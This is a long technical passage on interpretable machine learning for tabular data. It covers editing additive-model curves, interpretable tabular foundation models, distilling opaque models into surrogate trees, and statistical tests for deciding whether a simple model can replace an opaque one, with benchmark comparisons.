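| Risk is flat for heart rates from 40 to 120 | No patient has a recorded rate in this range, because the records contain 0 for a normal rate |

The right response depends on what explains the pattern. The heart-rate problem is in the data, so the developer would need to get the original readings and refit the model. The dip after age 100 is probably due to chance, and the developer could flatten it. The asthma curve is an accurate summary of the records but unsafe for deciding whom to admit, so the developer would need to edit it based on medical knowledge.

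Editing is simple because the curves are separate. The software shifts each curve to average zero over the training cases, so removing one leaves the average log-odds unchanged. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs for asthma, which are to delete the curve so that asthma has no effect or to redraw it so that asthma raises risk. A doctor would have to choose the size of the increase, because most of these patients had intensive care and it can't be estimated from the records. If asthma also appears in a pair term, that term needs checking too. Lenders could use the same approach to enforce monotonicity by flattening any stretch of a curve that slopes in the wrong direction.

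Refitting the model without the asthma column may not remove the pattern. Wheezing is also one of the 46 features, and its curve could pick up part of the effect, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it. Test error is a poor way to judge the repair, because the held-out asthma patients also received intensive care. A model that correctly treats asthma as dangerous will probably score slightly worse on them.

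All of this relies on someone noticing the problem. Researchers on the 1990s project had missed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Problems are harder to notice in a large model. The readmission model has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues didn't try to present all of it. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. That explains a single prediction, but reviewers could miss a harmful curve if it is never among a patient's top six terms.

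### What the curves do not show

Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal effects. The asthma curve combines the effect of the disease with the effect of the treatment it led to, and the plot does not separate them. A curve can also change when the developer refits the model after adding or removing other features.

How correlated features share credit depends on the fitting procedure. One patient in the readmission study had a predicted risk of 93%. Her four largest terms were counts of her hospital stays: ever, and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they added 1.1 to her log-odds, which triples the odds. But a stay last month counts in all four, so the sizes of the individual terms are weak evidence of which period matters. Each of the two identical columns in the earlier example likewise shows only half of the effect. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate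 Spurious Interactions* (2023) reports a related problem, that explainable boosting machines can include spurious pair terms with redundant features.

Chang and colleagues tested how much the curves depend on the method. On the COMPAS records, they compared the standard boosting machine with a greedy version that always updates whichever feature reduces the error most. The AUCs were almost identical, at 74.3% and 74.5%. The standard version showed a clear effect of race, and a spline model of similar accuracy showed a strong one, but the greedy version showed almost none. A reader of the greedy model might conclude that race plays no part in the data, when correlated features could be carrying the same information. Models of similar accuracy can therefore disagree, as described earlier, even when all of them are additive.

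The greedy version also did worse for some small groups. On income data, its loss was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose recorded race was "other". The COMPAS data include only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, too few to conclude much about either group.

The shape of a curve also depends on the method used to fit it. One set of intensive-care records contained the average value, 332, wherever a certain lung measurement was missing. Doctors rarely order this measurement for healthier patients, so predicted risk should drop sharply at 332. The boosting machine's curve showed this drop, but the spline was too smooth to show it and distorted the predicted risks for nearby values.

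Boosted trees can also produce jumps that aren't real. On the same records, the risk predicted by the boosting machine dipped near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones from a smooth formula, the boosted trees still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. At least part of the original pattern may therefore come from the method.

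Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall, though their coauthor Caruana helped develop the boosting machine. In their worst-case test of how well each method recovers known curves, the boosting machine scored only slightly higher than splines (38 against 35 on a scale of 100). A developer can fit the model with two methods and question any pattern that appears in only one. Error bars don't replace this check, because they show how a curve varies between samples with a single method.

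### Readable forms of tabular foundation models

Additive models now face stronger competition from tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given a table of past cases and a new case, such a model predicts the new outcome without further training. TabPFN and TabICL are two examples. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to make these models' predictions interpretable.

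Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace TabICL's last layer with a weighted average of past outcomes:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i\propto e^{-\gamma\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome of past case $i$, and $h$ is the network's internal description of a case, a list of 512 numbers. Past cases get larger weights if their descriptions are close to the new case's description, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weights shrink with distance. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first and last defaulted, the predicted risk is 70%. The method is called KernelICL, after the statistical technique of kernel regression.

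On 55 datasets, this version averaged 82.87% accuracy, compared with 83.05% for TabICL and 83.33% for a combination of several TabICL runs. But the weights were often too widely spread to inspect, about as diffuse as an equal weighting of 29% of the past cases. For a lender with 10,000 records, that would be 2,900 people. A version that uses only the five nearest cases is much easier to check, but its accuracy was 81.28%. Even five cases can be a lot to read. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, point out that nobody can take in a row of 500 columns at a glance the way they can a photograph.

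Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, produce a weighted sum of features instead. Their method, TICL³, uses a newer network, TabICLv2:

1. Have the network predict the outcome of every past case, without showing it that case's own outcome.
2. Fit one linear model to these predictions. All new cases share it.
3. When a new case arrives, use the network's internal descriptions to find the 400 most similar past cases.
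4. Fit a second linear model to the differences between the network's predictions and the shared model on those 400 cases.
5. Add the two sets of weights to get a linear formula for this one case.

Eisenberg and colleagues compared average accuracy on four collections of datasets, with at most 1,600 training cases in each dataset:

| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | Explainable boosting machine |
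|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 77.9% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% |

Across all 386 evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points behind the network. The boosting machine was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind the network, a larger gap than in the older comparisons with random forests and boosted trees. Larger training sets might change the gap.

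### Whether a readable final step is enough

The linear formula from TICL³ gives the exact class score for one applicant, before a last adjustment turns the scores into probabilities. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how her features affected the choice of similar cases or the weights. Recent credit inquiries could have a weight of zero and still matter, because if she had made five more, the network might have picked different past cases, which would give a different formula and perhaps a different decision. KernelICL has the same limitation, since a reader can see which past cases counted but not why the network treats them as similar.

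TICL³'s shared linear model, which is the same for everyone, was right 76.1% of the time on ten datasets, and 89.9% with the local correction. In tests on artificial data with known relevant features, TICL³'s weights identified those features better on average than the boosting machine did. LIME, a post-hoc method applied to the network, did better still, with an average score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for TICL³.

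Fitting an additive model is also hard to follow, since it involves thousands of small trees. But the fitting finishes before any applicant arrives, and from then on the curves are the whole model. A reader can move along one curve to see how five more inquiries would change the prediction. With KernelICL and TICL³, the network runs again for every applicant, so the model as a whole remains opaque. Miftachov and colleagues describe another system, GAMformer, which uses a foundation model to produce an additive model's curves. The network is used only during fitting, and the resulting curves can be read and edited like any others.

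A doctor using TICL³ might see a negative weight on asthma and change it in the shared model. But the second linear model accounts for any remaining difference between the shared model and the network, so it would tend to restore the asthma pattern.

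## Deriving a simple model from an opaque one

KernelICL and TICL³ run a neural network for every new case. Distillation uses the opaque model only to label training cases, so the resulting simple model can work without it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the inputs. They can be the original training cases, other real cases with unknown outcomes, or artificial cases.
2. Run the opaque model on each input and record its output. A predicted risk of 0.62 is more informative than the bare prediction "default".
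3. Fit a tree, an additive model or a formula $g$ to these outputs by minimising $D(g,h)+\lambda\,\text{size}(g)$. Here $D(g,h)$ is the average disagreement between $g$ and the opaque model $h$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for size.
4. Measure fidelity on real cases that played no part in the fitting. If the opaque model approves 85% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone already has 85% fidelity, so the result should be well above that.
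5. Measure fidelity again on cases unlike the training data, such as applicants with much lower incomes.

A single overall fidelity figure can hide regions where a surrogate is unreliable. For example, a surrogate tree with 92% fidelity overall might have 99% at one leaf and 60% at another. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises developers to flag unreliable regions, and *ReasonX* (2026) attaches a separate fidelity to each leaf of a surrogate tree.

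### TREPAN

When a program grows a tree from data, each question divides the cases further, so the questions near the leaves depend on very few of them. If 303 patients are spread evenly over the 16 leaves of a tree of depth 4, each leaf has about 19. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published in 1996, got around this by having a neural network label as many extra cases as the tree needed. Their program, TREPAN, works as follows:

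1. Label the training cases with the network and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Find the leaf where another question could raise fidelity most. Its score is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 30% of cases and 20% disagreement scores 0.06, ahead of one with 5% of cases and 40% disagreement, which scores 0.02.
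3. Generate artificial cases that would reach this leaf, until there are at least 1,000 including the real ones, and label them with the network.
4. Choose the question that best separates the network's outputs. It can have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. Stop splitting a leaf once the network gives almost all its cases the same output. Stop the whole tree at 15 questions.

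Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with two greedy programs that learned trees directly from the recorded outcomes. The first four columns of figures show accuracy on test cases:

| Dataset | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
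| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the directly trained ones on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter data. ID2-of-3 uses the same "at least two of three" questions, so those questions can't explain TREPAN's lead over it. TREPAN's trees were also smaller, averaging 10 questions on the protein-coding data, compared with 155 for C4.5. But an optimised tree might have done better than either greedy program, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation beats the best direct training.

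TREPAN's artificial cases can be unrealistic because it draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, constrained only by the conditions on the path to the leaf. For a lender, it could generate an applicant whose oldest account is 12 months old but whose accounts are 60 months old on average. The tree might then use some of its questions to match the network's behaviour for people who can't exist.

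### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose an opaque model is right in 850 of 1,000 two-class cases, and a surrogate agrees with it in 900. The surrogate's accuracy depends on where the other 100 cases fall:

- If the opaque model was right in all 100, the surrogate is wrong in all of them, and its accuracy is 75%.
- If the opaque model was wrong in all 100, the surrogate is right in all of them, because there are only two possible answers. Its accuracy is 95%.
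- If the disagreements are spread evenly, 85 of them are new mistakes and 15 are corrections, so its accuracy is 78%.

On the promoter data, the predictions of TREPAN's tree differed from the network's in 14.3% of cases, but the tree was only three percentage points less accurate. The tree must therefore have been wrong and the network right in about 9% of cases, and the reverse in about 6%.

A surrogate with high fidelity can also have poor accuracy. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. He measured fidelity and accuracy by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. The surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92, but its accuracy on actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

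Linear regression on the actual costs finds the linear formula with the lowest squared error on the training records, so no linear surrogate can have a lower squared error on those records. A linear surrogate also copies any error in the network that follows a linear pattern, such as overestimating every smoker's costs.

Eshbaugh used California house prices to test a network and its surrogate on data that differed from their training data. He trained both on areas in the middle 80% by income, where the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65. In the poorest 10% of areas, fidelity fell to 0.29. In the richest 10%, it stayed at about 0.65 even though the surrogate became more accurate than the network. The network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93 there, while the surrogate's rose from 0.72 to 0.84.

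### Surrogates that only explain

A developer can replace the opaque model with a surrogate, in which case the surrogate's accuracy matters most and its fidelity to the opaque model is only a means to accuracy. Or the developer can keep using the opaque model and use the surrogate to explain its decisions.

Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model still in use "must be wrong" in some cases. If a readable surrogate matched the model on every case, the lender could use the surrogate instead. If it matches on 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and the people relying on them don't know which.

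Exact copies exist for some models. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed how to turn any random forest or boosted-tree model into the smallest single tree that always gives the same output. But even that tree may be too large to read. Rudin's argument also assumes that whoever wants the explanation can change the model, but an outside investigator studying a secret model can't replace it, however good the surrogate is.

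A lender who has both models can run them on each applicant and withhold the explanation where their outputs disagree. Rudin's other objection is that a surrogate can give the right output for the wrong reason, which this check doesn't detect. Her example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. If scores fall with age along a curve, a straight line misses part of the effect, and race can pick up the remainder because the racial groups differ in age. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

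*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an approximate explanation can still help doctors. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, and people rely on them anyway. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the system highlighted the image regions that had influenced it. The radiologists were also more likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. A surrogate tree may not have the same effect as highlighted images. The gain from LIME in Hase and Bansal's experiment is more direct evidence, since LIME is a surrogate, but that experiment measured how well students predicted a model's output, not whether they made better decisions.

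Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with the defenders that being false does not by itself make a simplified model faulty. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that particles don't interact, yet it explains how gases behave at low pressure because the interactions hardly matter there. She contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 km, but those from farms as spreading much further. The 5 km limit made the calculation easier but put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. On the account of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She finds that leading methods for ranking features, and for finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision, often fail this test. She also cites Lakkaraju and Bastani on how misleading explanations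 can lead people to trust a model too much.

By Sullivan's standard, a surrogate that uses race in place of a curved age effect is a bad explanation for a defendant, because it misstates what affected the score. It could still be good enough for a court administrator who only wants to forecast how many people will score above 5. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* compares surrogates to toy models in science, which can give an elementary understanding without the predictive power of full models.

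A hybrid model avoids part of the dispute by using rules for the cases they handle well and the opaque model for the rest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a version by Wang and Lin that learns the rules together with the range of cases they cover, and reports the share of cases the rules decide. If the rules decide 70% of applications, only those applicants can get the actual reason for their decision.

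### When to distil and when to train directly

Distillation helps most when real labels are scarce but the opaque model can easily label new cases. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) makes this case for trees, which need a lot of data to learn the questions near the bottom. A hospital with 500 diagnosed patients and 50,000 undiagnosed ones could train a network on the 500, use it to label the rest, and grow a tree from all of them. The tree may still do slightly worse than the network.

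Training a tree on a network's predictions can also help when labels are noisy. Suppose a leaf of the tree contains 11 borrowers, each with a 40% chance of default. The best prediction for them is repayment, but there is a 25% chance that at least six will default, and a tree trained on those outcomes would predict default. A network that has learned the 40% risk from other, similar borrowers would label all 11 as likely to repay, so a tree trained on its labels would predict repayment. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports that a TREPAN tree was as accurate as the network it imitated on the very noisy exchange rates between the dollar and the German mark.

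Boix-Adserà (2024) proves in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that distillation can need very few cases. If the simple class can match the opaque model as closely as desired, the number of cases needed grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$, regardless of the size of either class, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed disagreement and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. To give a sense of scale, if a finished surrogate disagrees with the original on at least 5% of cases, the chance that 90 random cases show no disagreement is at most $0.95^{90}$, or about 1%.

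The guarantee doesn't ensure that the surrogate can be found quickly, and it fails if no simple model can match the opaque one. Finding the closest simple model may then take many cases. Boix-Adserà also cites work showing that repeated runs of distillation give the same surrogate only with a significant amount of data, so two developers could extract different trees from one network.

Distillation helps less when reliable outcomes are plentiful. A surrogate can reproduce the network's mistakes, including harmful patterns such as the low risk for asthma patients. It also has to fit a harder function, because the network's outputs reflect everything it has learned, including detail that may not improve predictions. A short tree might predict defaults about as well as the network but still imitate it badly. If the opaque model belongs to another company, a query limit also removes much of distillation's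 advantage.

A developer can also distil only part of the opaque model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN to choose the multi-feature terms of an additive model. For each case, the method hides different combinations of features, records how TabPFN's output changes, and identifies which features act together. The interactions found most often across cases become terms in an explainable boosting machine, which learns its curves from the real outcomes.

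On 79 small datasets, this usually predicted better than the boosting machine's standard way of choosing pairs of features. Its average rank among nine methods was 3.5 for predicting numbers and 3.1 for predicting classes, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for the standard way. Seven of the nine were variants of the new method, and ranks don't show how large the gains were. Some of the new terms also combine three features, which makes them harder to plot than pairs.

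### Trees and programs from control policies

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as a move in a game or a setting on a machine. Neural networks learn many of the best policies. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) proposes turning these policies into decision trees, which people can read and efficiently verify.

Small disagreements between the surrogate and the network matter more when each action affects the next situation. If the surrogate has a 99% chance of matching the network on each move, independently of the other moves, it has only a 13% chance of matching all 200 moves in a game. After one different move, the surrogate may face positions that the network never reached and that were missing from the surrogate's training data. A common remedy is to let the surrogate play, have the network label the positions that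 come up, and retrain the surrogate with those positions included. Developers can also give more weight to positions where a wrong move would do more harm, since a surrogate that differs from the network only on harmless moves may play just as well.

A program can express a repeated action more briefly than a tree can. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, used Karel, a teaching language for moving a simulated robot around a grid with commands such as "while the front is clear, move". They trained a neural network on 50,000 Karel programs and had it write new ones for six tasks. Its programs scored higher than those from LEAPS, an earlier method, on four tasks, the same on one and lower on one. It tried at most 63 programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278. But its best program for cleaning a house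 scored only 0.23 out of 1.1.

These programs were written to earn rewards, not to imitate an opaque policy. Krishnan and colleagues built a system that learned to imitate human beginners at chess. From 1,297 positions and moves, it produced logical rules that imitated the beginners better than random moves did. The same method could learn from a chess engine's moves, but they didn't test whether people could understand the rules. Other researchers have extracted code from small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

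### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network may learn a function that no small tree can match. Tree regularisation adds a penalty for this:

$$\min_h\ \big[\,\bar{L}(h)+\lambda\,\Omega(h)\,\big]$$

Here $\Omega(h)$ is the average number of questions per case in a tree fitted to imitate the network $h$. With $\lambda=0.01$, a network with a loss of 0.50 whose tree averages nine questions scores 0.59. A network with a loss of 0.52 whose tree averages four questions scores 0.56, so training favours the second network.

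The difficulty is that a slight shift in the network's weights usually leaves the fitted tree unchanged, and occasionally changes it abruptly, so the tree gives training no direction to follow. The method therefore uses a second, smaller network to estimate the number of questions:

1. Stop at intervals during training, label the training cases with the current network, and fit a tree to the labels.
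2. Record the network's weights and the average number of questions in the tree.
3. Train the second network to predict the number of questions from the weights. Its output changes smoothly, so it can serve as the penalty.
4. Continue training the main network, and update the second one as new records accumulate.

If $\lambda$ is too high, the main network may give the same output for every input, which a tree can reproduce without any splits. The penalty measures only the tree's size, so the developer still has to check its fidelity, meaning how often the final tree agrees with the network.

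Boix-Adserà's work suggests another property that would make a network easier to convert. Each path through a tree is a chain of conditions, such as "short history and a missed payment". If each such chain can be represented by a weighted sum of the network's hidden units, and the network computes a tree, his algorithm can recover that tree efficiently. He extracted trees from networks trained to learn a decision tree, but networks trained on ordinary records may not compute anything close to a small tree. His method also needs access to the hidden units, which TREPAN does not need.

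## Testing whether the simple model can replace the opaque one

A developer who has trained a readable model, or distilled one from the opaque model, still has to find out whether it can do the same job. That takes a test on cases that neither model has seen. Too few test cases can hide a real loss of accuracy, and careless tuning can make a loss appear where there is none. A fair test has six steps:

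1. Set a tolerance before anyone sees results. This is the largest loss of accuracy that the organization would accept in exchange for a readable model. A lender might accept two more mistakes per hundred applicants.
2. Give both models the same columns, the same preparation of the data and the same amount of tuning.
3. Train both on the same cases and test both on the same held-out cases. Choose settings on a third group of cases.
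4. Compare the models case by case, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy.
5. Repeat the comparison for predicted probabilities, for groups of people and for cases recorded later.
6. Replace the opaque model only if the whole interval lies below the tolerance.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and adding complexity gradually, for example by moving from a linear model to an additive one. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues advise starting with the opaque models. Either order works if the developer compares both models in the end, but adding complexity gradually also shows which addition improves accuracy.

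Unequal tuning can determine which model appears more accurate. The developers of IGANN, an additive model that learns its curves with small neural networks, reported that it could outperform the explainable boosting machine. Billa and colleagues found that the boosting machine was often more accurate. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's settings, which excluded pair terms from the boosting machine.

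### An example with 2,000 applicants

Suppose a lender with a tolerance of two percentage points tests both models on 2,000 past applicants:

| | Simple model right | Simple model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model right | 1,630 | 90 |
| Opaque model wrong | 70 | 210 |

The opaque model is right 86% of the time and the simple one 85%. If $b$ is the number of cases that only the opaque model gets right, $c$ the number that only the simple one gets right, and $n$ the number of test cases, the loss of accuracy and its standard error are:

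$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The loss is 20/2,000, or 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.63 points. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 2.2 points.

The simple model has not passed, because the interval extends past the two-point tolerance and the test therefore has not ruled out a larger loss of accuracy. The interval also includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the models are equally accurate.

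With 4,000 applicants in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.1 to 1.9 points. The loss would now be statistically significant, and the simple model would pass, because the loss is very probably smaller than the lender's limit.

The lender can estimate in advance how many test cases it needs. If exactly one of the models is right in 8% of cases, as here, and the simple model is truly one percentage point less accurate, about 6,300 test cases give an 80% chance of passing. If it is truly no less accurate, about 1,600 give the same chance.

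Comparing the models case by case makes the estimate more precise. If the lender treated 86% and 85% as results from two separate groups of applicants, the interval would be −1.2 to 3.2 points, almost twice as wide.

Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally costly. Suppose the 90 applicants whom only the opaque model got right included 60 defaulters, and the 70 whom only the simple model got right included 30. The simple model then misses 30 more defaults and wrongly refuses ten fewer good borrowers. If a missed default costs five times as much as a wrongful refusal, switching to the simple model costs the lender as much as 140 wrongful refusals, although it adds only 20 mistakes. The lender should therefore set its tolerance in money rather than in number of mistakes.

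### Probabilities, groups and later cases

A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk needs the model's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% default. Suppose a model gives 300 applicants a risk of 20%, and 90 of them default. The actual rate was 30%, so the lender undercharged the group. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal this error, because the model would predict repayment at either risk. The developer can check calibration by sorting each model's predictions into bands and comparing the average predicted risk in each band with the share of people who defaulted.

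A random test set usually contains too few members of small groups to compare the models reliably within each group. If 200 of the 2,000 applicants belong to a group, and exactly one model is right for 8% of them, the interval for the difference in accuracy is about plus or minus four points. Even if both models made equally many mistakes, the lender would need about 770 members of the group to rule out a two-point loss in accuracy. It may therefore have to collect extra cases from small groups.

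A random split takes the training and test cases from the same period, so it can't show how the models perform when conditions change. It is better to train both models on records up to some date and test them on later ones. Billa and colleagues simulated such changes. For models that predict numbers, they trained on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested on the remaining quarter. Decision trees and polynomial formulas fell in the rankings, while lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, held up better. A readable model is therefore not necessarily stable, though real changes may differ from these artificial ones.

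None of these checks would expose a flaw like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, so someone still has to read the model.

### The credit-scoring contest

The FICO loan data described earlier come from the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Chen and colleagues entered a two-layer additive model, which FICO's experts evaluated and the company gave an award. When Chen and colleagues later compared it with opaque models, they followed most of the steps above, including preparing the data the same way for each model.

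They first replaced each numerical column with yes-or-no conditions. For the external risk estimate, where a higher number means a safer borrower, the conditions were "below 64", "below 71", "below 76" and "below 81". An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all four, which adds 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points. Subtracting 1.094 for having a recorded value gives 1.799. An applicant with an estimate of 78 meets only the last condition and gets −0.326. Training does not allow negative points for the four conditions, so predicted risk can never rise as the estimate improves.

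The opaque models had no such requirement. Chen and colleagues trained each of them twice, on the prepared columns and on the original ones:

| Model | Accuracy, prepared columns | Accuracy, original columns |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | |
| One-layer additive model | 73.6% | |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 68.4% |
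| CART | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

If XGBoost had received only the original columns, the additive model would have led by 2.9 points instead of 0.6, and most of that lead would have come from preparing the columns. Logistic regression on the prepared columns is also an additive model, with a stepped curve for each feature. It performed as well as the neural network.

Chen and colleagues found the two-layer model significantly more accurate than CART, random forests, a second version of boosted trees and some of the neural networks, but they don't include XGBoost in that list. They also don't report how often the two-layer model was right and XGBoost wrong, or the reverse. If only one was right in 10% of the roughly 10,000 cases, the interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 0.6 points either side of the estimate. The two-layer model would then be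 between equally accurate and 1.2 points better, so a lender that tolerates even a small loss of accuracy could accept it.

These data are favourable to simple models, however. The applicants had already been screened to select people at risk of default, and every model was wrong about more than a quarter of them. As explained earlier, such noise narrows the gaps between models. The result may not carry over to a lender whose applicants are easier to tell apart.

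FICO has also described transparent additive models that it built to challenge its own US credit score, and concluded that highly predictive credit models don't need to be black boxes. This is FICO's account of its own technology, but the company has a commercial reason to care about accuracy.

### Choosing which simple model to test

Billa and colleagues' January 2026 benchmark is much broader than the FICO comparison, covering 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with two classes. The researchers tried up to 50 settings for each method on each data split, and they limited trees to a depth of six to keep them readable. But all sixteen methods were interpretable, so the results can't show whether replacing an opaque model reduces accuracy. On that question, Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against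 a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The benchmark is more useful for choosing which simple model to test. When the outcome was a number, the explainable boosting machine ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (a search for a short formula), IGANN and polynomial formulas, and then by trees and linear models. Symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger datasets, probably because its penalty for complexity kept the formulas very short even when the data could support longer ones.

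For outcomes with two classes, the boosting machine had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods performed too similarly to rank clearly. The researchers tried to predict which method would win from properties of the data such as the number of cases, the number of features and the overlap between classes. This worked for numerical outcomes but mostly failed for classes. A developer with a yes-or-no outcome therefore has to try several simple models.

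In this benchmark, optimised trees were much smaller than ordinary greedy ones but slightly less accurate. They could also take about a hundred times as long to train.

### Where simple models fall behind

The cost of a simple model can vary greatly between datasets. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared logistic regression and decision trees with opaque methods on seven datasets. They used the macro F1 score, which combines the share of each class that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right, then averages over the classes. On a scale of 100:

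| Dataset | Rows | Better of logistic regression and tree | XGBoost | Gap | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers leaving | 10,000 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 1.5 | 75.2 |
| Credit | 1,000 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 1.5 | 70.0 |
| Income | 48,842 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 2.8 | 79.5 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 3.6 | 94.8 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 93.2 | 97.4 | 4.2 | 95.5 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 84.4 | 94.2 | 9.8 | 87.8 |
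| Hand gestures | 9,873 | 44.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 | 63.4 |

A lender could reasonably accept the gaps in the first two rows, and the credit gap may be due to chance because there are so few cases. Few people would accept the gaps for forest cover and gestures. The forest cover problem is nearly noise-free, since the best opaque model that Elhadri and colleagues list for it reaches 97.6% accuracy, and complex models often do well when there is little noise.

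The gesture data are harder to explain that way. Even the best models in the paper classify only about two thirds of the cases correctly, yet a tree is still far less accurate than XGBoost. Low accuracy across all models therefore doesn't mean a simple model will match a complex one, because the learnable patterns may still depend on many measurements at once.

These gaps probably overstate how much less accurate readable models are, because Elhadri and colleagues tested no additive models or optimised trees. But a tree that scores 84.4 on half a million rows of forest data may be too large to read.

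The last column shows XNNTab, the researchers' own method, which they present as fully interpretable. It trains a neural network, breaks the network's internal activity into separate patterns, and predicts with a weighted sum of those patterns. Another program then labels each pattern with a short rule, such as "aged 20 or under and working at most 24 hours a week". On gestures, XNNTab performs almost as well as XGBoost.

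XNNTab's rules are much less complete than those in a rule list. The rule just quoted describes only 43% of the training cases that strongly activate its pattern, and some patterns have no rule but still affect the prediction. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are post-hoc and incomplete. A reader would need to check about three patterns for a typical spam decision, 29 for an income decision and 115 for a forest-cover decision. On forest cover, XNNTab is both less accurate than XGBoost and very hard to read.

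### Additive models against stronger rivals

Eisenberg and colleagues tested both additive models and boosted trees on the 386 classification evaluations described earlier. The table shows average accuracy:

| Collection | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| TabArena-Lite | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
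| TALENT | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| BeyondArena | 78.0% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 82.4% |

The additive model was within a point of CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, on three collections and two points behind it on TALENT. The additive model also beat logistic regression by four to eight points on every collection, which supports Rudin's argument that Breiman's idea of simple models was too narrow.

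Additive models did worse on 119 datasets with numerical outcomes. Eisenberg and colleagues measured the typical error as a fraction of the spread of the outcomes, so always predicting the average would score about 1. The additive model, a boosting machine, scored 0.601, CatBoost 0.537, and TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model, 0.479. The additive model's typical error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than the foundation model's.

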